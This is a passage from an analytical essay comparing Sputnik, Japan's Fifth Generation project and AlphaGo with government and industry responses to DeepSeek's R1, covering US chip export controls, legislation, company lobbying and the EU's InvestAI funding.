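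Scholars therefore look for cases in which the two motives would lead to different decisions. O'Neill cites the nuclear weapons that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo. Russia could already destroy the United States after suffering a first strike, so the new weapons changed nothing strategically, and O'Neill thinks their appeal was probably prestige. Levy gives the opposite example of Germany, which had built a navy to rival Britain's, largely for status on Renshon's account. In 1911–12 its leaders decided that status was not worth the cost, gave up the race and moved the money back to the army. Relations with Britain improved for a time.

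With AI, the motives are rarely so easy to separate. Chip controls and new data centres protect an American lead whether people value it for safety, profit or pride. Open models are a partial exception. Americans who mainly mind that the world is downloading Chinese models should want the best American ones published too, as a visible response. But the Chinese army could also download those American models, so people who mainly fear what China could do with AI should hesitate to publish them.

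## Earlier reactions to a rival's success: Sputnik, Japan's Fifth Generation project and AlphaGo

Sputnik comes close to testing status theory in a way that R1 could not, because American officials knew about the advance before the public did. For three years before the launch on 4 October 1957, intelligence officers had told their superiors that the Soviet Union could soon put a satellite in orbit. President Eisenhower stayed calm when it happened, and much of the alarm came from people who had not seen the reports, which is roughly what status theory predicts. The test is imperfect, though, because the public also learned something about Soviet missiles from the launch and may simply have been afraid of those.

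Two later shocks also led governments to start large programmes: a computer project that Japan announced in 1981 and the victories of a Google program over the world's best players of the board game Go.

### What Eisenhower's government knew

*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), published in the CIA's own journal, traces the warnings before Sputnik. In September 1954, a CIA official named Richard Bissell wrote that either the United States or the Soviet Union could probably launch a small satellite within three years. He proposed that the United States go first and "gain the prestige of this achievement". In formal estimates, analysts judged in December 1955 that the Soviets could have a simple satellite in orbit by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could launch one that year. These estimates covered only Soviet capability, and the analysts never had a firm launch date.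 On 30 September 1957, four days before the launch, the CIA circulated a report that left the impression that nothing was imminent.

This account comes from a CIA journal, and the CIA has an obvious interest in showing that it did not fail, but other documents support it. The most striking is NSC 5520, a planning paper of May 1955. It survives with a later cover memorandum, the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957). The paper predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever country launched first, and warned that a Soviet first might weaken other countries' will to resist communism. It estimated that a small American satellite would cost about $20 million. Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to Eisenhower, called the effort to launch first "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

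Eisenhower approved the satellite project but chose not to treat it as a race. His press secretary announced it that July in *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955). The administration then chose a navy design called Vanguard, whose rocket was still unfinished, over an army proposal that used an existing rocket and might have flown a year earlier. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, quoted by Ryan and Keeley, writes that the administration "rated science higher than speed". Eisenhower also wanted to keep military rockets secret and to avoid slowing the missile programme.

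He had another motive that he could not explain in public. If a harmless scientific satellite crossed other countries without objection, spy satellites could later do the same. Walter McDougall used declassified papers to draw attention to this motive in his history *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), though historians still disagree about how much it mattered. The Soviet launch helped to set the precedent. According to the National Security Council's minutes (1957), the deputy defence secretary observed at a meeting on 10 October that Sputnik had passed over practically every nation and that none had protested.

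At the same meeting the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, reported that the launch "had not come as a surprise". Eisenhower told everyone who might face Congress or the press to say that the country had a good plan and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, worried that American scientists would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians. Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information agency, argued that repeated defeats would do tremendous damage, though he said he wasn't sure he believed this himself. He asked whether anyone had plans for a manned satellite or a trip to the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every branch of science.

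He did care about American prestige, and in the same discussion he asked whether it would suffer if the American satellite flew lower than the Soviet one. But he thought prestige mattered less than the missile programme and its secrets.

Eisenhower's reassurances about Sputnik were hard to believe. On 9 October he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Part of his confidence came from photographs taken by U-2 spy planes, which suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles. In November, Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused, so the public did not know about this evidence.

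### How alarmed Americans were, and who alarmed them

A year later the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls at a Washington seminar and concluded that ordinary Americans had mostly reacted calmly to Sputnik. According to the record of that discussion, the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), only about half of Gallup's respondents were surprised, and half of a sample in Washington and Chicago saw a blow to American prestige. In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days. Michael thought any trauma was among politicians in Washington, who had mistaken newspaper headlines for public opinion.

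His evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. In one of the polls he cited, 46% thought America was at least level with Russia, but 49% thought it was behind, including 36% who thought it would catch up and 13% who thought it was dangerously behind. American Heritage adds that Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in missiles.

Timing probably explains some of the difference. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, told Scientific American for *Sputnik Moments* that concern did not peak until two months later. By then the Soviets had put a dog in orbit, and the rocket carrying the first American satellite had exploded in front of the world's press. Polls from October would have been too early to show this. Many Americans were unworried by a single Soviet success, but found it harder to dismiss a second one and a public American failure,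 much as Larson had feared.

Within two weeks of Sputnik's launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that American prestige abroad had taken a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance.

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, did more than anyone to make Sputnik a political issue. He called it a "second Pearl Harbor", and NASA records that he was planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. According to The Space Review, his aide George Reedy advised him that good politics and statesmanship rarely coincided so closely. The hearings opened on 25 November and ran for six weeks. NASA's *60 years ago* counts 73 expert witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of testimony. Johnson was attacking a Republican president, but the hearings seem to have changed his own views as well. He began by treating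 space as a battlefield and later became interested in its scientific and commercial uses.

### What Congress and the Pentagon founded

The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958 to run its space and missile-defence research. ARPA started with $520 million, some of it relabelled existing funding. It soon lost most of its space work, and its budget fell as low as $186 million before recovering. The agency survived by backing long-range research. *The Sputnik surprise*, an account by the agency itself, now called DARPA, credits it with helping to create materials science as a field.

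Most of the civilian space work went to NASA. Eisenhower was at first unenthusiastic about creating a new space organisation, but he signed the law establishing NASA in July 1958, and it opened on 1 October.

The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958, is the clearest example of people using the alarm over Sputnik to pass a policy they already wanted. In the previous three Congresses, the Senate had passed bills for federal spending on education, and all of them had died in the House. On the day Sputnik went up, Senate committee clerk Stewart McClure sent his chairman, Lister Hill, a memo suggesting that they call the next one a defence bill, according to the Senate history that STS Infrastructures quotes. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center confirms that Hill and his co-author in the House, Carl Elliott, gave the bill its new name. Elliott had wanted federal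 scholarships since he won his seat in 1948, his former aide told WHYY for *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. The act provided roughly $1 billion (Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) gives ten times that, which is probably a slip). *Sputnik*, an article on science teaching, quotes Robert Divine's history of the period, which calls the satellite a "catalyst" for a reform that had been developing for a long time.

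Sputnik did more than speed up changes that were already under way. Yearly federal spending on military, nuclear and space research rose from under $5 billion in 1959 to over $13 billion in 1964, more than double the roughly $6 billion it would have reached on its late-1950s trend. Later events, such as the first Soviet manned flight in 1961 and President Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon, account for part of the difference, but the gap is too large to be only a change of timing. Some restraint was still possible despite the rivalry, and the nuclear powers suspended their weapons tests in late 1958.

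### The missile gap

Sputnik's rocket was a converted intercontinental missile, so many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have a large force of them. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. American intelligence agencies were also forecasting a rapid Soviet build-up, but they disagreed widely about its size. The 1960 forecasts below come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum. The later ones come from a joint estimate of September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published.

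| Estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The CIA had forecast 6 to 15 times the true number. Even the Army and Navy, the most cautious forecasters, had forecast at least twice the true number. The Air Force gave the highest figure both times, and it would also have received many of the bombers and missiles bought to close the gap.

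The analysts believed that Soviet leaders had found their first intercontinental missile too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and had decided to wait for a better one. Sputnik had shown that the rocket worked, but not how many the Soviets would build, and the military balance depended on that number.

How much Kennedy knew is less certain. According to Military Wiki, which is not a strong source, Dulles briefed him on the differing estimates in July 1960, and Kennedy's defence secretary announced in February 1961 that there was no sign of a large Soviet missile programme. If so, Kennedy could have known during the campaign that the missile gap was in doubt, but not that it was false, because the decisive evidence came later.

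The fear had some basis, though people were worried about the wrong missiles. The September estimate also confirmed 250–300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. In October 1957 the deputy defence secretary had told the National Security Council that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than his department had thought. The Soviet lead in satellites was also real but short, since the United States had one in orbit early in 1958. That lead was partly due to Eisenhower's own choice.

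### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign delegations to a conference and presented a plan for a new kind of computer. Earlier generations of computers were named after their components, such as valves and transistors. The fifth would use many processors working in parallel to reason by formal logic, and the ministry hoped this would lead to machines with something like intelligence. Sputnik and R1 already existed when they alarmed other governments, but this time the alarm was over an announcement, since nobody in Japan had built such a computer.

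Specialists had grounds for doubt, because the ministry had been organising joint research among Japanese companies since the late 1960s with limited results in software. But according to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the delegations went home thinking that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and might come to lead the world in computers.

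The United States and Europe responded quickly to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1983 DARPA, which the Pentagon had founded after Sputnik, began Strategic Computing, a programme on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years. American companies pooled research in a joint venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Britain's government and industry put about £350 million into the Alvey programme, and the European Commission set up ESPRIT, whose first phase cost about 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it from companies. Strategic Computing, Alvey and ESPRIT each cost more than Japan's project, which cost a little less than ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, between 1982 and 1994 (Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*).

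Japan never gained the lead that these programmes were meant to counter. When the Japanese project wound down, a New York Times report, reproduced by San José State University, found no clear products, though the project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. The ministry stopped funding such large computer projects. Strategic Computing did not produce general machine intelligence either. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the rivalry as a decade of unprecedented investment in computing. That may be the fairest description, since the rivalry brought a great deal of money to a young field that needed it.

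The effect in Europe was more specific, according to the same *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. Before 1981, companies and universities in different European countries had hardly worked together, and most researchers looked to the United States for leadership. After ESPRIT and Alvey, it became normal for governments to fund joint research at the stage before product development. The project itself keeps the report on file, and the title suggests an interest in finding good effects. The claim is still believable, because the project could have changed how European researchers collaborated even if its machines didn't work.

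Japan's Fifth Generation project gives less support than Sputnik to the idea that a shock only sets existing plans in motion. In the United States, DARPA had funded AI research since the 1960s, so Japan's announcement enlarged an effort already under way. In Europe, the announcement may have helped create new programmes.

### AlphaGo and China's national plan

Go is an ancient Chinese game with so many possible positions that computers had long played it badly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top player, three games to none. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the match against Ke, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

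On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). It set goals for 2020 and 2025, and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September the government set up an office under the science ministry to carry out the plan, with 15 other agencies taking part.

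Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, gave the best-known account of the connection in his book *AI Superpowers*. He called the Go matches China's Sputnik moment and stressed that the plan had appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat. He added that Chinese investors had responded, providing 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017.

Those dates weaken the argument. Two months is very little time to write a national strategy and get sixteen agencies to agree on it. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, called the plan "much-anticipated" when it came out, so observers already knew it was coming. The science ministry got the lead because of its part in earlier AI programmes (New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*). AI had by then been in China's national strategy for years, with billions in research funding, according to the Asia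 Society's introduction to an extract from Lee's own book. More than half of 2017 had also passed before investors had a call to answer. Even before that call, around the time of the match with Ke Jie, as many as 120 people were turning up to a 60-place machine-learning course at Tsinghua University, MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* reports.

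AlphaGo could still have influenced the plan, since the first match took place sixteen months before it. CNAS (2017), a think tank in Washington, cites two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI and who told The New York Times that the games had spurred politicians to invest. The professors were in a position to know, but advisers who want more money for their field also have a reason to say this. Most likely, the first match helped persuade politicians to support work that specialists had already begun, and the second affected little except how people later told the story.

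China was behind in AI research in 2017, so the feared gap was real in this case. But AlphaGo was odd evidence for it, because it showed what one laboratory could do with a board game and very little about which country would make better use of AI in factories or armies. By the time of R1, Chinese companies were within months of the American frontier, although private money and engineers' ambitions had at least as much to do with that as the targets in the government's plan.

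### How much three cases can show

In two of the three countries that raised the alarm, people had wanted the eventual policy for years. This is unsurprising, because ministries and legislators always have unfinished plans, so almost any response to a shock can be traced to an earlier proposal. It is more useful to ask which plans the shock helped. Sputnik helped school funding, which had failed three times. It also eventually helped Larson's idea of a Moon flight, which Eisenhower had brushed aside, but not Eisenhower's own plan to carry on as before.

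Sputnik, the Fifth Generation project and AlphaGo are a biased sample, because people remember them for what governments founded afterwards. If officials had noted a surprise but founded no agency in response, nobody would call it a Sputnik moment. To find out how often a rival's success leads to a new programme, a historian would need a list of technical surprises compiled without regard to what followed them. The three cases are also connected. The United States created DARPA in response to Sputnik, and DARPA later ran the American response to the Fifth Generation project. Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo a Sputnik moment because his readers knew what had followed Sputnik.

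Three cases are enough, however, to show that a government can know a rival is capable of a spectacular success and still fail to prepare its public. Experts with secret information can overestimate the rival several times over. A programme can also produce something valuable even if the fear behind it was mistaken, as ARPA and Europe's joint research did. Nobody can say whether the same money would have done more good if governments had spent it without the fright. For the American education bills, the record of the previous three Congresses suggests that the money would not have been spent at all.

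## How the US government and AI companies used DeepSeek

In 1957 a Senate clerk suggested a new name for an old education bill, and Congress passed it the following year. American officials may similarly have used DeepSeek to relabel existing plans. For each measure described as a response to the company, it helps to ask whether it was under way before the alarm of 27 January 2025, whether officials named DeepSeek when they explained it, and whether its funding, scope or date changed afterwards. The last question matters most, because officials can cite DeepSeek without changing the plan.

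| Measure | Already under way? | DeepSeek named? | Change after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January 2025 | yes | no | none in the $500 billion plan |
| Schumer's speeches, January 2025 | AI was already his priority | yes | no bill or sum attached |
| Hawley's decoupling bill, January 2025 | no sign of it | yes | a new bill, at first without cosponsors |
| Bans on government devices, from January 2025 | no | yes | new rules for one company's products |
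| Licence rule for H20 chips, April 2025 | yes | by lawmakers | possibly an earlier date |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | yes | Chinese models in general | possibly more support for open models |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | yes | not in the announcement | other events probably set the date |

### Stargate and the first speeches

Stargate could not have been a response to the alarm. OpenAI announced it on 21 January, six days before Nvidia's record loss, when builders were already at work on the first site in Texas. R1 had come out only the day before, which was too little time to arrange $500 billion of investment. Meta also decided before the market fell to spend $65 billion on AI and other infrastructure that year.

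The alarm affected the companies' schedules. Sam Altman said on the Monday of the crash that OpenAI would bring forward some releases, and Fortune reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had trained its model. The companies made these changes within hours or days, while a change in federal policy usually takes months.

President Trump did not attach any programme to his "wake-up call" remarks. He told House Republicans that he hoped Americans would find the "same solution" instead of "spending billions and billions", although he had promoted Stargate a week earlier. On the same day he threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), Robert Trager of Oxford University said the threat was in "clear tension" with the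 push to build data centres. A person familiar with the plans told Fortune (2025) that Trump's meeting that Friday with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been several weeks in the planning, although it looked like a crisis meeting.

AI had been Chuck Schumer's priority since the previous Congress, before DeepSeek's success. In his longer speech, he warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere", and that losing the race to artificial general intelligence would be far worse than DeepSeek's success. He asked for legislation and investment but did not specify a bill or an amount.

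### A decoupling bill and bans on government devices

Some measures would probably not have existed without DeepSeek. On 29 January Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, joint AI research and American investment in Chinese AI. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), his office cited DeepSeek and the fall in technology shares. Hawley had criticised China for years, but this bill was new. Inside Global Tech (2025) noted that it had no cosponsors or companion bill in the House at the time.

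Hawley proposed this sweeping bill in the first week, without much support. An import ban that covered software could have applied to any American who downloaded R1. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, objected that the bill could hold back American research more than Chinese research. The objection is strong for R1, because DeepSeek had published a training method that American laboratories wanted to study.

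Bans on government devices were narrower and more successful. That week, *US Congress Bans DeepSeek Use in Offices* (Li, 2025) reported that Congress had told its own offices not to use DeepSeek. The governor of Texas barred the app from state devices on 31 January, and the governors of New York and Virginia followed in February. In the House, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Officials could act quickly because they had already banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from government devices.

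These bans meet all three tests, but they covered only a small part of what DeepSeek had released. The main worry was that the app sent users' data to servers in China. An American company that ran the published weights on its own machines sent no data there, and the app bans did not affect it.

John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to the national security adviser on 29 January. They asked for a rule against federal purchases of AI systems built on Chinese models, with exceptions for intelligence and research. They also asked for limits on such systems in critical infrastructure. Their committee later published *DeepSeek Unmasked*.

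### What AI companies asked for

On 23 January, four days before the market fell, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House then invited comments, which gave AI companies a chance to say what they thought DeepSeek's success meant.

OpenAI wrote on 13 March that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and compared the risk of building on its models to that of using Huawei equipment. OpenAI asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material, relief from state AI laws, help building infrastructure, and restrictions on Chinese models. Calling DeepSeek state-controlled went beyond the public evidence, because the hedge fund High-Flyer had paid for its work. The copyright request also had little to do with R1, since publishers and authors had been suing OpenAI over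 its training data since 2023.

A week earlier, Anthropic had instead used R1 to argue that the government should test both American and foreign models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It reported that R1 answered most questions about these weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic also wanted tighter chip controls, including on the H20. Dario Amodei had been campaigning for chip controls before most people had heard of DeepSeek.

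Nvidia, which sells the chips, praised R1 as a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", meaning that a model gives better answers when it does more computing on each one. It added that running such models takes large numbers of Nvidia chips. All three companies drew conclusions that suited their businesses. Those conclusions could still be true, and Anthropic's test results at least gave officials something new to check.

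### American open models

The Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called for leading open models "founded on American values" and argued that they could become the standard for businesses and researchers worldwide. It also told the government's AI testing centre to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the unfavourable comparison of DeepSeek that September.

Trump had ordered the AI plan before DeepSeek caused alarm. Government support for open models was older still, since the Biden administration had decided in 2024 not to restrict them. R1 gave the government a new reason to promote them, because a Chinese company now offered one of the best free models. The plan set no budget for building a rival to R1, and most of the help it proposed was easier access to computing power for start-ups and universities.

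On 31 January, Altman wrote in answer to a question from the public that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models. In August the company released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI may already have been considering the move, but R1 had made its closed approach harder to defend.

American companies still chose Chinese models after the American releases, for their low prices, good performance and easy customisation. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,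 and to build up American alternatives. The proposed restrictions are close to what Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had requested 22 months earlier, so the issue was evidently still unsettled.

### The H20 rule and its reversal

Curbs on the H20 were under discussion well before R1. A Reuters report in Arab News traced the idea to the Biden administration. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said senior officials had been discussing it for more than half a year and that DeepSeek "highlights it".

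R1 strengthened the technical case. Until then, officials had concentrated on chips for training. The H20's fast memory makes it good at inference, which means running a model to produce answers. Reasoning models need a lot of inference, both to answer users and to write the many trial answers used in their training. A chip that is poor at ordinary training can therefore still help make a better reasoning model.

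Lawmakers from both parties cited DeepSeek when they asked for the rule, but some of their claims were doubtful. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that DeepSeek's model had made "extensive use" of the H20, whereas DeepSeek's papers name the H800 as the training chip. DeepSeek may have used H20s to run the finished model rather than to train it.

The decision to restrict H20 sales was confused. On 9 April, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that officials had put on hold a rule they had worked on for months, after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club and Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. But that same day the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China, and on 14 April it made the requirement indefinite. The reason it gave Nvidia was that the chips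 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on the chips, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

DeepSeek may have brought the rule forward by weeks or months, though nobody has published the documents that would prove it. The public pressure also let Chinese companies see the rule coming and stock up on chips. Feng and Allyn cite a report that the companies bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025.

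The ban lasted three months. At his confirmation hearing as commerce secretary in January, Howard Lutnick had accused DeepSeek of getting around the controls and told Chinese companies to "stop using our tools to compete with us" (Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025)). In July, when the White House said that H20 sales could resume, he explained that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology (Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025)). DeepSeek had not changed in the meantime, but Huang had been lobbying and met Trump on 10 July. Deccan Herald reported that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, now agreed with Huang. The government then announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from the sales.

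In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25% surcharge. The difference is large on the government's own scale, called total processing performance:

trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each number.

The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 2,400. The H200 performs about 989 trillion and has a rating of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

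The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. Officials would now consider each application instead of presuming refusal, though approval was not guaranteed. Sellers also had to send samples to an independent American laboratory, keep sales to China below half of what they sold in the United States, and show that American customers would not have to wait. Still, within a year of the letters asking for a ban on the H20, a company could apply to sell China a far better chip.

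Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which a Chinese success with American chips leads to more controls. This cycle fits the first half of 2025 quite well, but it does not fit these reversals. After the first half of the year, Nvidia's commercial interests and Trump's dealings with Beijing seem to have influenced policy more than the memory of R1 did.

### The rule before the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which the old rules did not clearly forbid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company a significant amount of computing power. It also requires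 a licence to supply chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American-owned customers there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), give the threshold for a "significant" amount as a combined rating of 12 million. In H200s that is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

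The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 had the same rating per chip, for a total of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. A Chinese company would now need a licence to rent a cluster of that size abroad.

DeepSeek is not the obvious reason for the rule. The department named no Chinese company in its announcement, and it had been promising new rules since May 2025, when it decided not to enforce a worldwide licensing system that President Biden had introduced just before leaving office. The timing had more to do with recent events. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, pointed to reports that the department had ignored smuggling, and to Huang's resignation the week before over an affair with an executive at a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Lutnick's department issued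 it. Reuters added that Trump often takes punitive action on technology before meetings with Beijing.

One part of the rule does resemble a request that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi made during the alarm of 2025, for strict licensing of shipments to countries such as Singapore. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, although most of the chips went to users elsewhere. The two got part of what they asked for, but only after almost two years and a scandal.

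### Proof that export controls fail, or that they were too loose

Nearly everyone who disagreed about export controls before January 2025 found support for their position in R1. One camp took it as proof that controls don't work. DeepSeek had come close to the best American model while the controls were in force, and the limits on its chips had spurred some of its engineering. Controls also give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei more money to improve its chips. On this view, controls lose the United States sales and influence and delay China only briefly.

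The most persuasive evidence for this camp came later, from Huawei. Trump approved H200 sales to China after concluding that Huawei already sold AI systems of comparable performance, a person familiar with the discussions said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). If China can get the same performance at home, a ban on American chips achieves less. But China also needs enough chips, and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Feng and Allyn in April 2025 that it could not make enough for its own needs and depended on Nvidia for the rest. Trying to keep Chinese developers "addicted" may also fail because, as the research firm Rhodium Group pointed out, Beijing wants to end its dependence on American technology and may keep working towards that whatever Washington sells.

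The other camp thought the controls had been too weak and too slow. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure" in a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The senators blamed lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers for the year the government took to ban the H800. They wanted the Trump administration to restrict the H20, act against smugglers and strengthen Biden's worldwide licensing system. The administration dropped that system three months later, which suggests that citing DeepSeek had limited influence, even when senators from both parties did so.

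This camp could also point to Liang Wenfeng's complaint about access to chips and argue that the controls had not yet had their full effect. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's capacity for training AI by only 10–15%. He expected them to take another year or two to "really bite", as American companies installed newer chips that China could not buy.

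DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, so R1 is weak evidence that a ban on such chips would fail. It more strongly suggests that the first version of the export controls was poorly designed to keep China behind.

But the senators probably expected too much from better rules. They thought that with prompt enforcement DeepSeek "would likely not have been able to train R1 as effectively". V3 needed only 2,048 chips for two months, and the senators reported in the same letter that brokers had smuggled tens of thousands of H100s into China. With smuggling on that scale, export controls will not stop a determined company from completing one training run. They can still limit how many experiments it can run, how large its next model can be and how many customers it can serve. Efficient methods make these limits more important, because each extra chip then does more useful work. Senator Jeanne Shaheen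 made a similar point when she objected to the H20 reversal, arguing that if DeepSeek needed only weaker chips, selling China more of them would help it.

Neither view has been properly tested since R1. DeepSeek stayed about eight months behind the best American models until the spring of 2026, although Bresnick's argument implied that the gap should eventually grow. Meanwhile, the US government banned H20 sales to China, allowed them again and opened the way to H200 sales, and billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to foreign data centres that Chinese companies used. The November 2026 rule could be a better test if officials enforce it for a few years, which they have not yet done with any version of the controls.

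## How European governments used DeepSeek: InvestAI, OpenEuroLLM and calls for a European equivalent

Europe was already behind the United States in AI when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Europeans usually blamed this on a shortage of money and computing power, but R1 made that explanation harder to defend. DeepSeek had come close to the frontier with chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, while companies in Paris or Berlin could buy better chips and had not done the same. In an AFP report carried by Space Daily, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence called it a "tragedy" that Europe, with so many able AI researchers, had not produced DeepSeek.

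Others found the same fact encouraging. Laurent Daudet, chief executive of the French AI company LightOn, told AFP that "to innovate, you don't need $500 billion", a dig at Stargate. Two days after the market fall, Semafor's *European AI firms encouraged by DeepSeek in scramble to catch up* (2025) described a more optimistic mood in Europe than in America. The optimism was partly commercial. In The Star's *DeepSeek gives Europe's tech firms a chance to catch up* (2025), Hemanth Mandapati, who runs a German start-up, said he was saving a lot of money with DeepSeek and his users noticed no difference. Like the firms whose shares rose in Zhao's study, he was buying AI rather than selling it, and buyers can benefit from a cheap model wherever it is made.

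*DeepSeek and Trump 2.0*, from the newsletter EU AI Policy Monitor, reported that several EU officials also thought Europe could finally compete. It argued against this view, partly because even cheap models need computing infrastructure, and the big cloud companies were best placed to profit from wider use. Those companies are mostly American, so European start-ups might get cheaper models but still pay Amazon or Microsoft to run them.

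European leaders mostly announced funding and chips. If R1 had shown that these matter less than people thought, leaders might have been expected to put most of their effort into researchers and open models instead.

### What the €200 billion contained

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was already talking about AI as a race before DeepSeek caused alarm. In a speech at Davos on 21 January, the day after R1 came out, she described a "race against time" to deal with problems such as climate change and to seize the opportunities of AI, according to the World Economic Forum (2025).

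On 11 February, Ursula von der Leyen closed an international AI summit in Paris by announcing InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion. She said Europe was not too late because "the AI race is far from being over" (Euronews 2025). She also wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative*. In MacDonald and Parent's terms, she was seeking status as a member of a group, which is easier to get than first place.

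Most of the €200 billion was other people's money:

| Part | Amount | Expected source |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion | private investors, over five years |
| InvestAI, for gigafactories | €20 billion | the EU, member states and private investors |
| InvestAI, for everything else | €30 billion | a similar public and private mix |

More than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral, had announced the first and largest part of the funding the day before. Fortune (2025) reported that von der Leyen presented the European funds as a "top up" to this private money, and that the first EU money would come from existing programmes. Open Future's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) gives the same division and adds that €20 billion of the €50 billion top-up would go to the first four or five gigafactories, which are very large AI data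 centres.

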